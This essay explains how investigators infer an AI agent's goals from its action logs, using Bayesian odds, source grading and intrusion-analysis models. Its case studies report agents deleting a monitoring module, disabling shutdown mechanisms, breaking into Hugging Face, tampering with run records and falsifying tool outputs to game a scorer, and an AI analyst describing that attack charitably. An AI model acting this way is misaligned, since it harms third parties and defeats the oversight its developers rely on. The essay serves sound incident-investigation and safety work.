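# Inferring an AI agent's goals from its action logs, and stating how sure one is

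## Goals, intentions and the traces an agent leaves

Inferring an AI agent's goals from its action logs is a kind of incident investigation. An agent here is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. When an agent does something it should not have done, investigators usually learn what happened well before they learn why, and they have to infer what the agent was trying to do from the stored record of the run. Some researchers call this model forensics. Much of its method comes from incident responders, who reconstruct break-ins to computer systems, and from intelligence analysts, since both make the same kind of judgement about human adversaries.

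In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to speed up a web service, and the agent deletes a module that sends a copy of every command the agent runs to a monitoring team. At least three explanations fit. The agent may have cut the module because it slowed down each command, as it would have cut any slow code. Its instructions may have included a line about clearing out old logging code, and it wrongly thought the module qualified. Or it may have wanted to work unobserved.

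The right fix depends on which explanation is true. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay that opens with nearly the same case, points out that if the agent was only reducing delay, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the agent misread its instructions, it needs better ones. The essay cites work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda on models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, although their instructions forbade it. The models stopped doing this once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. But an agent that wants to escape monitoring will look for a way around the filter, and clearer wording will not help because the agent already understood the instructions. The company then needs defences that work even when an agent is trying to defeat them, and those cost much more.

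Guessing wrong in either direction leaves the underlying problem in place. A company that responds to subversion with a filter will wrongly believe it has solved the problem. If the agent only misread an ambiguous instruction, heavy containment is unnecessary and does not make the instruction any clearer.

### Goals, beliefs and aims

A goal is an outcome that explains and predicts an agent's choices across different situations. This definition applies whether or not the agent is conscious. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because doing so predicts what it will do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one formal version, a measure that scores an agent by how well an assumed utility function (a numerical ranking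 of outcomes) predicts its behaviour.

The words "across different situations" matter most in that definition. If the coding agent's goal was speed, it should also have cut other slow code that night, and it should leave a fast monitor alone. If its goal was to escape monitoring, it should cut the fast monitor too.

An agent may have no single goal to find. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, with the worry that a model may be "split-brained", with one internal circuit driving an act while another represents a negative judgement of it. The essay adopts a pragmatic definition of a motivation as any simple factor that helps explain the model's behaviour in many contexts, without taking a position on the model's inner workings.

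In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) treat belief in the same way. They say a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief. They add that knowing two of an agent's desires, beliefs and actions often lets an observer predict the third.

Goals are hard to infer from a log because it shows only actions, and an action follows from a goal and a belief together. The same action can therefore fit many combinations of goal and belief. The coding agent may have wanted speed and believed the module was useless, wanted to obey and believed the module was on the list, or wanted to please its user and believed the user resented the monitoring team. Some combinations found in practice are ones few people would have thought of. When Anthropic looked into a case of Claude Opus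 4.5 inventing web search results, it found that the model had taken the situation for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, and was ignoring the material as it had been trained to do.

An observer can usually tell what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most of it, and can then infer what the animal believes from its movements. Smith and colleagues note that neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model are settled, and that its beliefs shift with context far more than an animal's do.

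The largest investigation of this kind so far shows how much an observer can misread an agent's goals by missing one of its beliefs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the safety lab Redwood Research. At least a fifth of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own runs. The agents believed that the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed, would read those records and fail any agent that had obtained the answer by an unintended route. The belief was false, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could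 have passed by handing in answers they had already worked out. Given their belief, the wish for a passing score is enough to explain the tampering, which could otherwise look like hiding from people. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about the tampering always concerned the scorer.

The same incident shows why a single term for "what the agent wanted" is too coarse. One agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. Its immediate aim, the result that step was meant to produce, was to get files from the server. Its further aim, what it wanted the files for, was to learn how the scorer worked and, beyond that, to get a pass. A disposition is a lasting tendency that would also show up in other tasks and under other instructions. Wijk and colleagues could say a fair amount about aims. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have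 done worse things in different circumstances. That is a question about disposition, and one incident could hardly have settled it.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* follows Shah and colleagues in also classifying harmful acts by what the agent knew. An act is a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew the act went against what its user intended and did it anyway. The agent's goal does not determine which it is. If a coding agent deletes the module for speed, with no concern about being watched, the deletion is a mistake if the agent took the module for dead code, but misalignment if it knew the company wanted the module kept.

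Some cases are hard to classify as either a mistake or misalignment. Anthropic describes one in its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real systems during security exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised its target as a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it and it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. So it did not know it was breaking the rules, which makes the attack a mistake by the definition above. Anthropic nevertheless counts it as misalignment, of a kind it calls recklessness, because the model almost never questioned its assumption. Neither term fits well when an agent doesn't know something because it didn't check, so investigators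 should say which they are applying and why.

### What an action log contains

An action log, or transcript, is the stored record of one agent run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says it should include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's prompts, outside content the agent took in (such as web pages), the model's reasoning text, its actions and replies, and metadata such as timestamps and identifiers. The paper also recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of the scaffolding, the code between the model and its tools. These can show whether an agent that seems to ignore an error ever received the error message.

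For the deleted module, the prompts would show whether there was an instruction the agent could have misread, and the tool outputs would show whether it had ever measured the delay.

These records can be very long. In Anthropic's transcripts, reasoning and tool calls alternate with no human turn in between, and the longest timeline it published, for a model called Claude Mythos 5, has 1,881 actions. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The files included only approximate start and end times for each run, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions before they could tell which agent did what first.

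After a human intrusion, responders find logins, network connections, malicious files and perhaps a command history, nearly all of it on the victim's side. They mostly can't recover the intruder's thinking or abandoned plans. An agent's log comes from the agent's own side and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. It may also include the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts or answers, which has to be weighed like any other evidence. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what the model said it believed.

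Investigators can also often resample a run, which means running the model again many times from a chosen point in the transcript. A model's output is partly random, so a log records only one of many possible outcomes. Another model in Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model, stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its environment was real. When Anthropic resampled the run, the model kept attacking in most of the other trajectories, so the log alone would have made its restraint look more dependable than it was.

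To make it possible to rerun an agent, Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact model version and settings, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds snapshots of the file system. Live websites will have changed since the original run. The model must also still be available. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal OpenAI model behind roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

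### Three borrowed traditions

Attack-stage models divide an intrusion into steps. The best known is the Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011 and which has seven stages, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a much larger catalogue, ATT&CK, which groups real attackers' techniques by purpose. Placing an act in one of these schemes suggests its immediate aim, but anyone using them has to assume there is an attacker. For example, ATT&CK has long listed disabling monitoring tools under the evasion of defences, and an agent that deleted a monitoring tool only because its code was slow would fall under the same heading.

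The structured comparison of hypotheses comes from intelligence analysis, where Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set out the standard method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the rival explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, marks how well each item fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Heuer wanted to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible story and then collecting support for it. Model forensics uses a looser version. *Model Incrimination*, which investigates six settings in which models behave badly, draws its hypotheses from the chain of thought and tests them by changing the agent's environment. Since nobody can look up the true motive, the paper relies on independent experiments that support the same explanation.

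Intelligence agencies also define the words they use for probability. Under the American standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. Analysts separately state their confidence, which reflects the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgement. An investigator might find it likely that the coding agent was reducing delay, but have low confidence because half the log is missing. AI incident reports rarely do this. Wijk and colleagues write that the Hugging Face attack "seemed primarily motivated by" an interest in how the scorer worked, which one reader may take to mean a 60 per cent chance and another 95 per cent.

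### How evidence shifts the odds

Behind all three traditions is one question: how far should a piece of evidence move an investigator from one explanation towards another? Bayes' rule answers it, and it is easiest to use in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Evidence is diagnostic when this ratio is far from 1.

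Suppose the investigator of the deleted module at first considers delay six times as likely as escape, and a misread instruction three times as likely as escape. This gives escape a probability of 10 per cent. The investigator then finds in the log that the agent also removed the line in the change record that would have revealed the deletion. The investigator judges that an agent trying to escape monitoring would do this 30 times in 100, and an agent with either innocent motive once in 100, a likelihood ratio of 30. The odds of escape against delay rise from 1:6 to 5:1, and against a misreading from 1:3 to 10:1. The probability of escape rises to about 77 per cent.

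The deletion raised the alarm, but it contributes nothing to this shift because all three explanations account for it equally well. The tests the agent ran afterwards don't contribute either, since a careful agent would run them whatever its goal. If the investigator finds another clue, they can multiply again, but only by a ratio that takes the earlier clue into account. For example, once the investigator knows about the missing line, a comment in the agent's reasoning about tidying the change record adds little new evidence.

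All these numbers are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If innocent agents delete such lines 5 times in 100, the ratio falls to 6 and the probability of escape falls to 40 per cent.

The starting odds are also open to dispute. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations, which is a reason to start sceptical. But the cases were chosen to make that point, so they cannot be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour is benign. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that researchers find such behaviour by searching for it, which leaves its frequency in ordinary use unclear.

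Resampling can replace part of this guesswork with counting. The investigator can give the same agent a few hundred similar clean-up jobs in which the slow module has nothing to do with monitoring, and count how often it removes the line from the change record. That frequency estimates how likely the removal is under the innocent explanations. The same estimate for an agent that wants to escape monitoring is much harder to get, because it would require agents known to have that goal. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence, so the 30 in 100 remains a judgement for now.

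## Checking whether the record is complete and true

In the example of the deleted monitoring module, one log entry changed the odds by recording that the agent had removed a line from the change record. If that entry is wrong and the line was lost in a crash, the odds should not have changed. Before weighing any evidence, investigators therefore need to establish which events the record contains, which it omits and which it misstates.

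### What to ask for

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes an investigator might want to tell apart into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that fails or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled its inputs. It may overlook or misunderstand something, choose badly, or carry out a good plan badly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

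One incident can involve all three. The coding agent may have deleted the module because training had rewarded fast code, because its instructions mentioned old logging code, and because it misunderstood what the module did.

To separate the causes, investigators using the framework need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. User prompts and outside content mostly bear on contextual causes, and a developer's record of changes to the model bears on system causes. The agent's reasoning text and actions bear on all three kinds of cause. A published incident report can leave out sensitive material, but Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs, training details and the state of each tool before, during and after use, and to give them to investigators on request. Investigators have to ask quickly, because companies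 delete logs. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. This is close to the difference between a mistake and misalignment. Finding out which happened would take the reasoning text and the full logs.

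### Grading the source and the item separately

Intelligence services in NATO countries grade reports with the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence devised around the time of the Second World War. A letter from A to F grades the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 grades the credibility of the particular item. The grader should choose each independently, because a source's general reliability doesn't determine whether a particular item is true.

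With an AI agent, the source is whatever system produced the record, and one transcript can combine records from several systems. The table shows one way to apply the grades. Its lower half uses the example of a log entry showing that an agent uploaded a file to an outside server.

| Grade | Usual meaning | Example from an agent's records |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A separate system, out of the agent's reach, keeps the log, which has matched other records in every check |
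| B | Usually reliable | The same kind of log, except that it loses short stretches when the agent's environment restarts |
| C | Fairly reliable | Tool output from an environment that the agent could alter, with no sign that it did |
| D | Not usually reliable | Log files that the agent could edit, in a run where it discussed editing them |
| E | Unreliable | Tool output from a stretch of the run in which the agent falsified other outputs |
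| F | Cannot be judged | A new logging tool that nobody has checked |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The server's own records show the same upload |
| 2 | Probably true | There is no outside record, but the agent's later steps only make sense if the file is there |
| 3 | Possibly true | The agent had the means to upload a file, and little else bears on the question |
| 4 | Doubtful | The agent's later steps treat the file as missing |
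| 5 | Improbable | The server's records for that day look complete and show no upload |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | There is nothing to compare the entry with |

Reasoning text needs two separate grades, one for whether the model wrote it and one for whether it is true. A transcript can be excellent evidence that the model wrote a certain sentence about its reasons, even when the truth of that explanation deserves no better than a 6.

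The code has well-known weaknesses. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of how intelligence services weigh testimony, finds its categories vague and notes reports that most sources are graded B2, which sounds favourable without committing the grader to much. The code also has no rule for combining its two grades, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply the two underlying probabilities and compare the result across hypotheses. People also struggle to judge the two separately. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed 74 intelligence analysts various pairs of grades and asked how trustworthy the information was. The analysts gave more weight to the letter for the source than to the number for the information itself. For agent logs, the code is probably most useful as a reminder to ask about both the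 reliability of the source and the credibility of the information, with the answers written out in words.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, whose tasks require an agent to break into a program through one specified vulnerability. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, and many agents given those programs looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had used the main message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded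 four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI made the connection by comparing records with Hugging Face. Among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced in response to the break-in. *From Unreliable Sources* explains why such a match can be good evidence even when both sources are unreliable. Two people who have had no contact have a one in ten million chance of guessing the same seven-digit number. An analyst still has to rule out a common origin, such as a taxi firm's phone number that both people already know. A common origin was possible here, because the agents had found some credentials on the public internet, where another intruder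 could have found them too. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account, which a second intruder would poorly explain.

Agreement among the agents should count for much less. Many shared the false belief about the scorer, but they had read one another's messages and the same paper about ExploitGym, and nearly all were copies of two models.

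All three kinds of cause in Ezell and colleagues' framework seem to have contributed. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, many tasks were impossible, and the agents misunderstood the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could document the last two from the tasks and transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so their evidence is weakest on system factors.

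### How much of the record was missing

Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI three times and received more data each time. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used.

The investigators tested this set against their separate copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators traced only three of these to an agent. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more closely and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25 per cent. Its search also missed some agents, so the true share was probably a little higher. Wijk and colleagues put it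 at roughly 30 per cent.

Fifteen messages are too few to estimate a proportion precisely. Three out of fifteen is compatible with a true share between about 4 and 48 per cent, while a quarter of 300 gives a range of about 20 to 30 per cent. The rise from three to six also means that the first search missed at least half of what was there, and a larger sample would not have fixed that.

For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent whose transcript contained the message board's address. It returned 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 after overlaps were removed. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time an AI analyst traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. It traced six more to an agent but not to an action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or because a restart of the agent's environment had erased that part. It could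 not trace the last message to any agent. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 per cent of it.

This test measures coverage of only one message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and any that never wrote there could not appear in the sample. Over 90 per cent of the agents already established on the board joined the attack, but that figure cannot be taken as the rate for ExploitGym agents in general. There is also little evidence of what agents did with their discoveries when it was time to submit an answer, because a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once in the early hours of 12 July and some transcripts lack their endings.

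Fuller records also changed how the investigators understood messages they had already read. The word PHASEONE kept appearing, and they had thought it referred to a stage of some large project. From the fuller records, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually referring to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

### How a keyword search can distort a finding about motive

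A set of transcripts chosen by keyword can mislead investigators about motive even if every transcript in it is accurate. Suppose 1,000 agents attack a company, 200 of them to steal answers and 800 to learn how the scorer works. Agents that want answers spend their time in the company's private data, so a search for the names of its internal systems catches 60 per cent of them. The others do much of their work elsewhere, and the search catches only 15 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

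| | Wanted answers | Wanted to understand the scorer | Share wanting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Agents the search caught | 120 | 120 | 50% |

The investigators now have 240 transcripts, and stealing answers looks two and a half times as common as it was. In terms of odds:

odds in the sample = true odds × (catch rate for one motive ÷ catch rate for the other)

Here the true odds of 1:4 become 1:1, because the search is four times as likely to catch an agent that wants answers. Reading more transcripts from the same search would not help, since they carry the same bias. Investigators who knew both catch rates could correct the odds by dividing them by the ratio of the rates, but to estimate the rates they need some cases chosen without the keyword, such as a random sample of messages.

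OpenAI's later search also used a keyword, but it was less likely to favour one motive because agents with many different aims used the message board. Wijk and colleagues could use the resulting set to piece together the long-running projects to fool the scorer, from which the attack had grown. A set chosen for signs of intrusion was bound to underrepresent those projects.

### Entries that the agents falsified

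A complete record can also be wrong. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set, agents had falsified some tool outputs, so the transcript showed results the commands had not produced. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and obvious on inspection. They expect the true number to be somewhat higher, because the AI-run search behind the figure missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. They looked for subtler falsification and found none. They argue that if any agent had hidden its tampering completely, the transcripts should also contain partly successful attempts. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that an agent found a method that worked.

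Grading a source by how often it has been right gives little protection against deliberate deception. *From Unreliable Sources* points out that an adversary can feed an analyst many true but unimportant reports before telling a single harmful lie. Similarly, a transcript with ten thousand true entries would earn a high grade even if the one entry that bears on the agent's motive were false.

The possibility of forgery mainly weakens evidence in the agent's favour. Suppose the coding agent's log contains a timing test which shows that the monitoring module slowed down every command. The investigator judges that such a result would appear 60 times in 100 if the agent was reducing delay, and 2 times in 100 if it was escaping monitoring, a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of delay. But suppose an agent trying to escape would forge the result one time in ten. The probability of seeing it under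 that hypothesis is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118

and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.60 ÷ 0.118, or about 5. However rare a genuine result would be, the ratio can't exceed 0.60 ÷ 0.10, which is 6. An entry that incriminates the agent keeps most of its force, since the agent had little reason to forge it. The one in ten is invented, and the 7 per cent from the Hugging Face case should not take its place. That figure counts transcripts with any falsified output at all, which is a different thing from the chance that a particular output is false.

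The usual remedy is a second record that the agent could not reach. Wijk and colleagues used a copy of the message board for this purpose, but it was imperfect because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, so they think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered. Agents had also posted under one another's names, often enough that some began signing their messages cryptographically on 13 July. The name on a message was therefore weak evidence of who wrote it until the investigators had traced the message to a transcript.

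Innocent gaps in a record can look like concealment. When an agent's environment reset, its recent work disappeared from both its memory and the transcript, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it saw messages of its own that it did not remember sending. An investigator who had only the board and the shortened transcript might have thought the agent was lying.

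### Putting events in order

An investigator who argues that an agent did something because of a message has to show that the agent read the message first. Within one transcript, the order of the entries normally shows whether it did. Comparing the order of events across several agents requires a common clock, which the Hugging Face transcripts did not provide.

Wijk and colleagues estimated the time of each step from moments when the agent learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with nine steps in between, the fifth is placed at 10:10.

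They checked the method by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of the estimates fell within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had close neighbours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions. Ten of these fell between known times, and the estimates for those ten were right to within a few minutes.

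Errors of this size don't matter for the overall course of a week-long incident, but they can reverse the apparent order of two agents' actions. According to the reconstructed times, one agent falsified a tool output well before the message board existed, which would mean it could not have picked up the idea there. The investigators think the entry is probably wrong, either because the timestamp is bad, the transcript is out of order, or the event was not really tampering. A claim that one agent influenced another is safe only if the gap between the two events is clearly larger than the likely error at that point in both transcripts.

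### AI models as analysts

Nobody could have read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They ran twelve searches across the whole set for behaviour such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and checked selected passages by hand. The investigators say they had to defer substantially to the AI analysts, which produced well over a thousand pages.

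The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool outputs. The results also depended on how an analyst applied its instructions. Earlier searches for interest in tampering used looser criteria, which included some other tampering with the scorer, and found it in around half of the agents instead of a fifth.

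GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which is a more serious problem for judging motive. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. If an analyst describes conduct charitably regardless of the agent's goal, its charitable summaries are little help in working out what that goal was.

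GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. It ran about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and those agents had cooperated in activity they knew was out of bounds. The investigators worried that reading the transcripts might even lead an analyst to side with the agents. They noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but were not confident they would have caught one.

Using a model that took no part would remove that conflict, though another model might be just as charitable. Investigators can reduce these errors by asking analysts to return the original passages with enough context to judge them, and by measuring how many cases the analysts miss. They could plant 100 known cases of the behaviour in the transcripts and count how many an analyst finds. If it finds 80 of these and 96 real cases, there are probably about 120 real cases in total. This estimate assumes that real cases are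 as easy to spot as planted ones, which is least likely when an agent was trying to hide what it did.

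## Placing actions in the stages of an attack

An investigator with a sound record in the right order still has thousands of separate actions to make sense of. Incident responders usually sort them into stages, such as choosing a target, getting in and taking data. A stage label names an immediate aim, such as getting into an account. Stage models help only indirectly in working out the goal behind that aim, because their designers mostly wanted to stop attacks.

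### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at Lockheed Martin, introduced the Cyber Kill Chain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (2011). Their paper deals with well-funded groups that attack the same organisations for years to steal military or commercial secrets. The table lists the chain's seven stages, and its last column roughly indicates what each stage can show about the intruder's purpose.

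| Stage | What the intruder does | What it can show about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Which people or technologies interest the intruder |
| Weaponisation | Packs malicious code into a harmless-looking file, such as a PDF | Skill and resources, but hardly any purpose |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, often by email | Whom the intruder wants to reach |
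| Exploitation | Sets off the code through a software flaw or by tricking a user | Very little |
| Installation | Adds a backdoor, a hidden way to return | A wish to stay or come back |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for directing the captured machine | A wish to keep giving it instructions |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or uses the machine to attack others | The most, since different purposes lead to different actions here |

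The model is a planning tool for defenders. For each stage, Hutchins and colleagues list defences that could detect, block or disrupt the intruder. An intruder has to complete all seven stages, so a defender who reliably blocks any one stage stops the attack. The order of the stages also helps analysts reconstruct an attack. An analyst who discovers an intruder at a late stage can assume that the earlier stages succeeded and look for their traces.

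To learn what intruders want, Hutchins and colleagues recommend studying whom the intruders target over many intrusions and what data they take. Their case study shows how little one can infer from the stages without this information. In March 2009 someone sent Lockheed Martin staff three emails with malicious attachments. One was about the committees of an aeronautics institute, one was about a missile defence conference, and one had the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". The analysts tied all three to the same campaign because the attachments carried an identical backdoor. The company's defences worked each time, so the table of evidence lists "actions on objectives" as "N/A" for all three. The first two subjects fit a spy looking for aerospace secrets, but they are also obvious bait for anyone writing to employees of a defence company, and the backdoor would have been equally useful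 to a thief or a saboteur.

### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) breaks an intrusion into events. Each event has four linked features: an adversary, a capability (the adversary's tools and techniques), infrastructure (the accounts, addresses and machines it works through) and a victim. In one event of the Hugging Face attack, the adversary was an OpenAI agent, the capability was a malicious dataset, the infrastructure was a leaked user account and the victim was a Hugging Face server. Analysts follow the links from a feature they know to one they don't. For example, a malicious file may lead them to the address it contacts, and the address may lead them to other victims.

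The model's main use is to document intrusions and connect related ones. Its first axiom is that in every intrusion event an adversary takes a step "towards an intended goal", so anyone who uses the model assumes a goal from the start. Caltagirone and colleagues place intent outside the four core features, in an optional extension on the relationship between adversary and victim, which covers what the adversary needs and what the victim has that could meet that need. This extension may be the most useful part for an investigator of motive. Hugging Face, for example, hosted datasets related to the tests the agents were taking, and that fact narrows down the likely purposes more than the label "exploitation" does.

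Caltagirone and colleagues also distinguish the operator, who carries out the intrusion, from the customer, who benefits from it. This distinction also works well for AI. If a criminal tells an agent to steal a password file, the agent is the operator, the criminal is the customer, and most of the purpose is in the criminal's instructions. OpenAI gave its agents a test but did not ask them to attack Hugging Face, so the attack had no human customer whose plans could explain it.

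A victim can also become infrastructure in a later event, and the kill chain has no good way to show this. OpenAI reports that agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face to pass commands to the Hugging Face machines they had captured. Someone who looked only at the traffic to that dataset could mistake the dataset for the agents' target.

### ATT&CK's tactics and techniques

MITRE's ATT&CK grew out of experiments in detecting intruders who were already inside a network. Defenders use it as a common vocabulary for what intruders do, and test teams use it as a list of behaviour to imitate. ATT&CK classifies that behaviour by tactic and technique. A tactic is the reason for an action, such as obtaining credentials or moving to other machines. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, such as guessing passwords.

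This makes ATT&CK the most explicit of the three about purpose, but its tactics are nearly all immediate aims. A single technique can belong to several tactics. For years MITRE listed the use of valid accounts under four tactics, because an intruder with somebody's password can use it to get in, stay in, gain more privileges or avoid notice. Logging in this way may not look like an attack. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes an intruder who entered Lockheed Martin's network in 2011 with legitimate credentials. "We thought at first it was a new person in the department", the company's director of cybersecurity recalled.

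### How analysts inferred purpose in two human cases

ATT&CK has one technique for encrypting a victim's data to do damage, whether the attacker is a criminal who wants a ransom or a saboteur who wants the data gone. In June 2017, investigators had to work out which kind of attacker was behind NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, mainly through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Infected computers displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin and told victims to send the attackers an identification code.

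In working ransomware of this type, the attackers use the code to recover the key that unlocks the victim's files. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky Lab found that NotPetya's code was random and had no connection to the key, so the attackers could not have restored anyone's files. Petya, the older ransomware on which NotPetya was partly based, had a working code.

Extortionists, unlike saboteurs, have a strong reason to keep such a mechanism working, because victims stop paying once they hear that payment is useless. Criminals could have broken it by accident, so the faulty code alone did not prove sabotage, but the attackers' choice of a Ukrainian program as the way in also suggested it. In 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The most important evidence came from the point where an extortionist and a saboteur would act differently, because until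 then both would have broken in, spread and encrypted files in much the same way.

Olympic Destroyer shows how a clue can mislead. In February 2018 this malware disrupted the Wi-Fi, website and ticketing of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony. One of its files contained a header, a hidden record of the tools used to build the program, that exactly matched malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Kaspersky researchers compared the header with the rest of the file and found that those tools could not have produced the file. Somebody had copied the header from the North Korean malware. Other analysts had noticed similarities to Chinese groups. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and NotPetya.

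The false clue was about the culprit, but an analyst who gets the culprit wrong usually gets the motive wrong too. An analyst who trusted the header would have looked for North Korea's reasons for spoiling its neighbour's Games. Russia's grievance was that the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under its own flag because of doping.

The two clues differ in what a faker would have had to give up. The header had no effect on how Olympic Destroyer worked, so copying it meant giving up almost nothing. An extortionist who broke the payment mechanism to look like a saboteur would have lost the income. An AI agent can fake a name on a message or a comment in a script just as easily as the header, but it is much harder for it to disguise a wish to pass a test by handing in an answer that fails.

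### Stage models for AI agents

MITRE also has a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, with tactics modelled on those of ATT&CK. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* reproduces an ATLAS case in which a researcher registered an account that looked like a company's official page on Hugging Face, and employees of the company joined it. The steps are labelled with tactics such as "Resource Development" and "Defense Evasion", and the labels would be the same if a thief had taken those steps.

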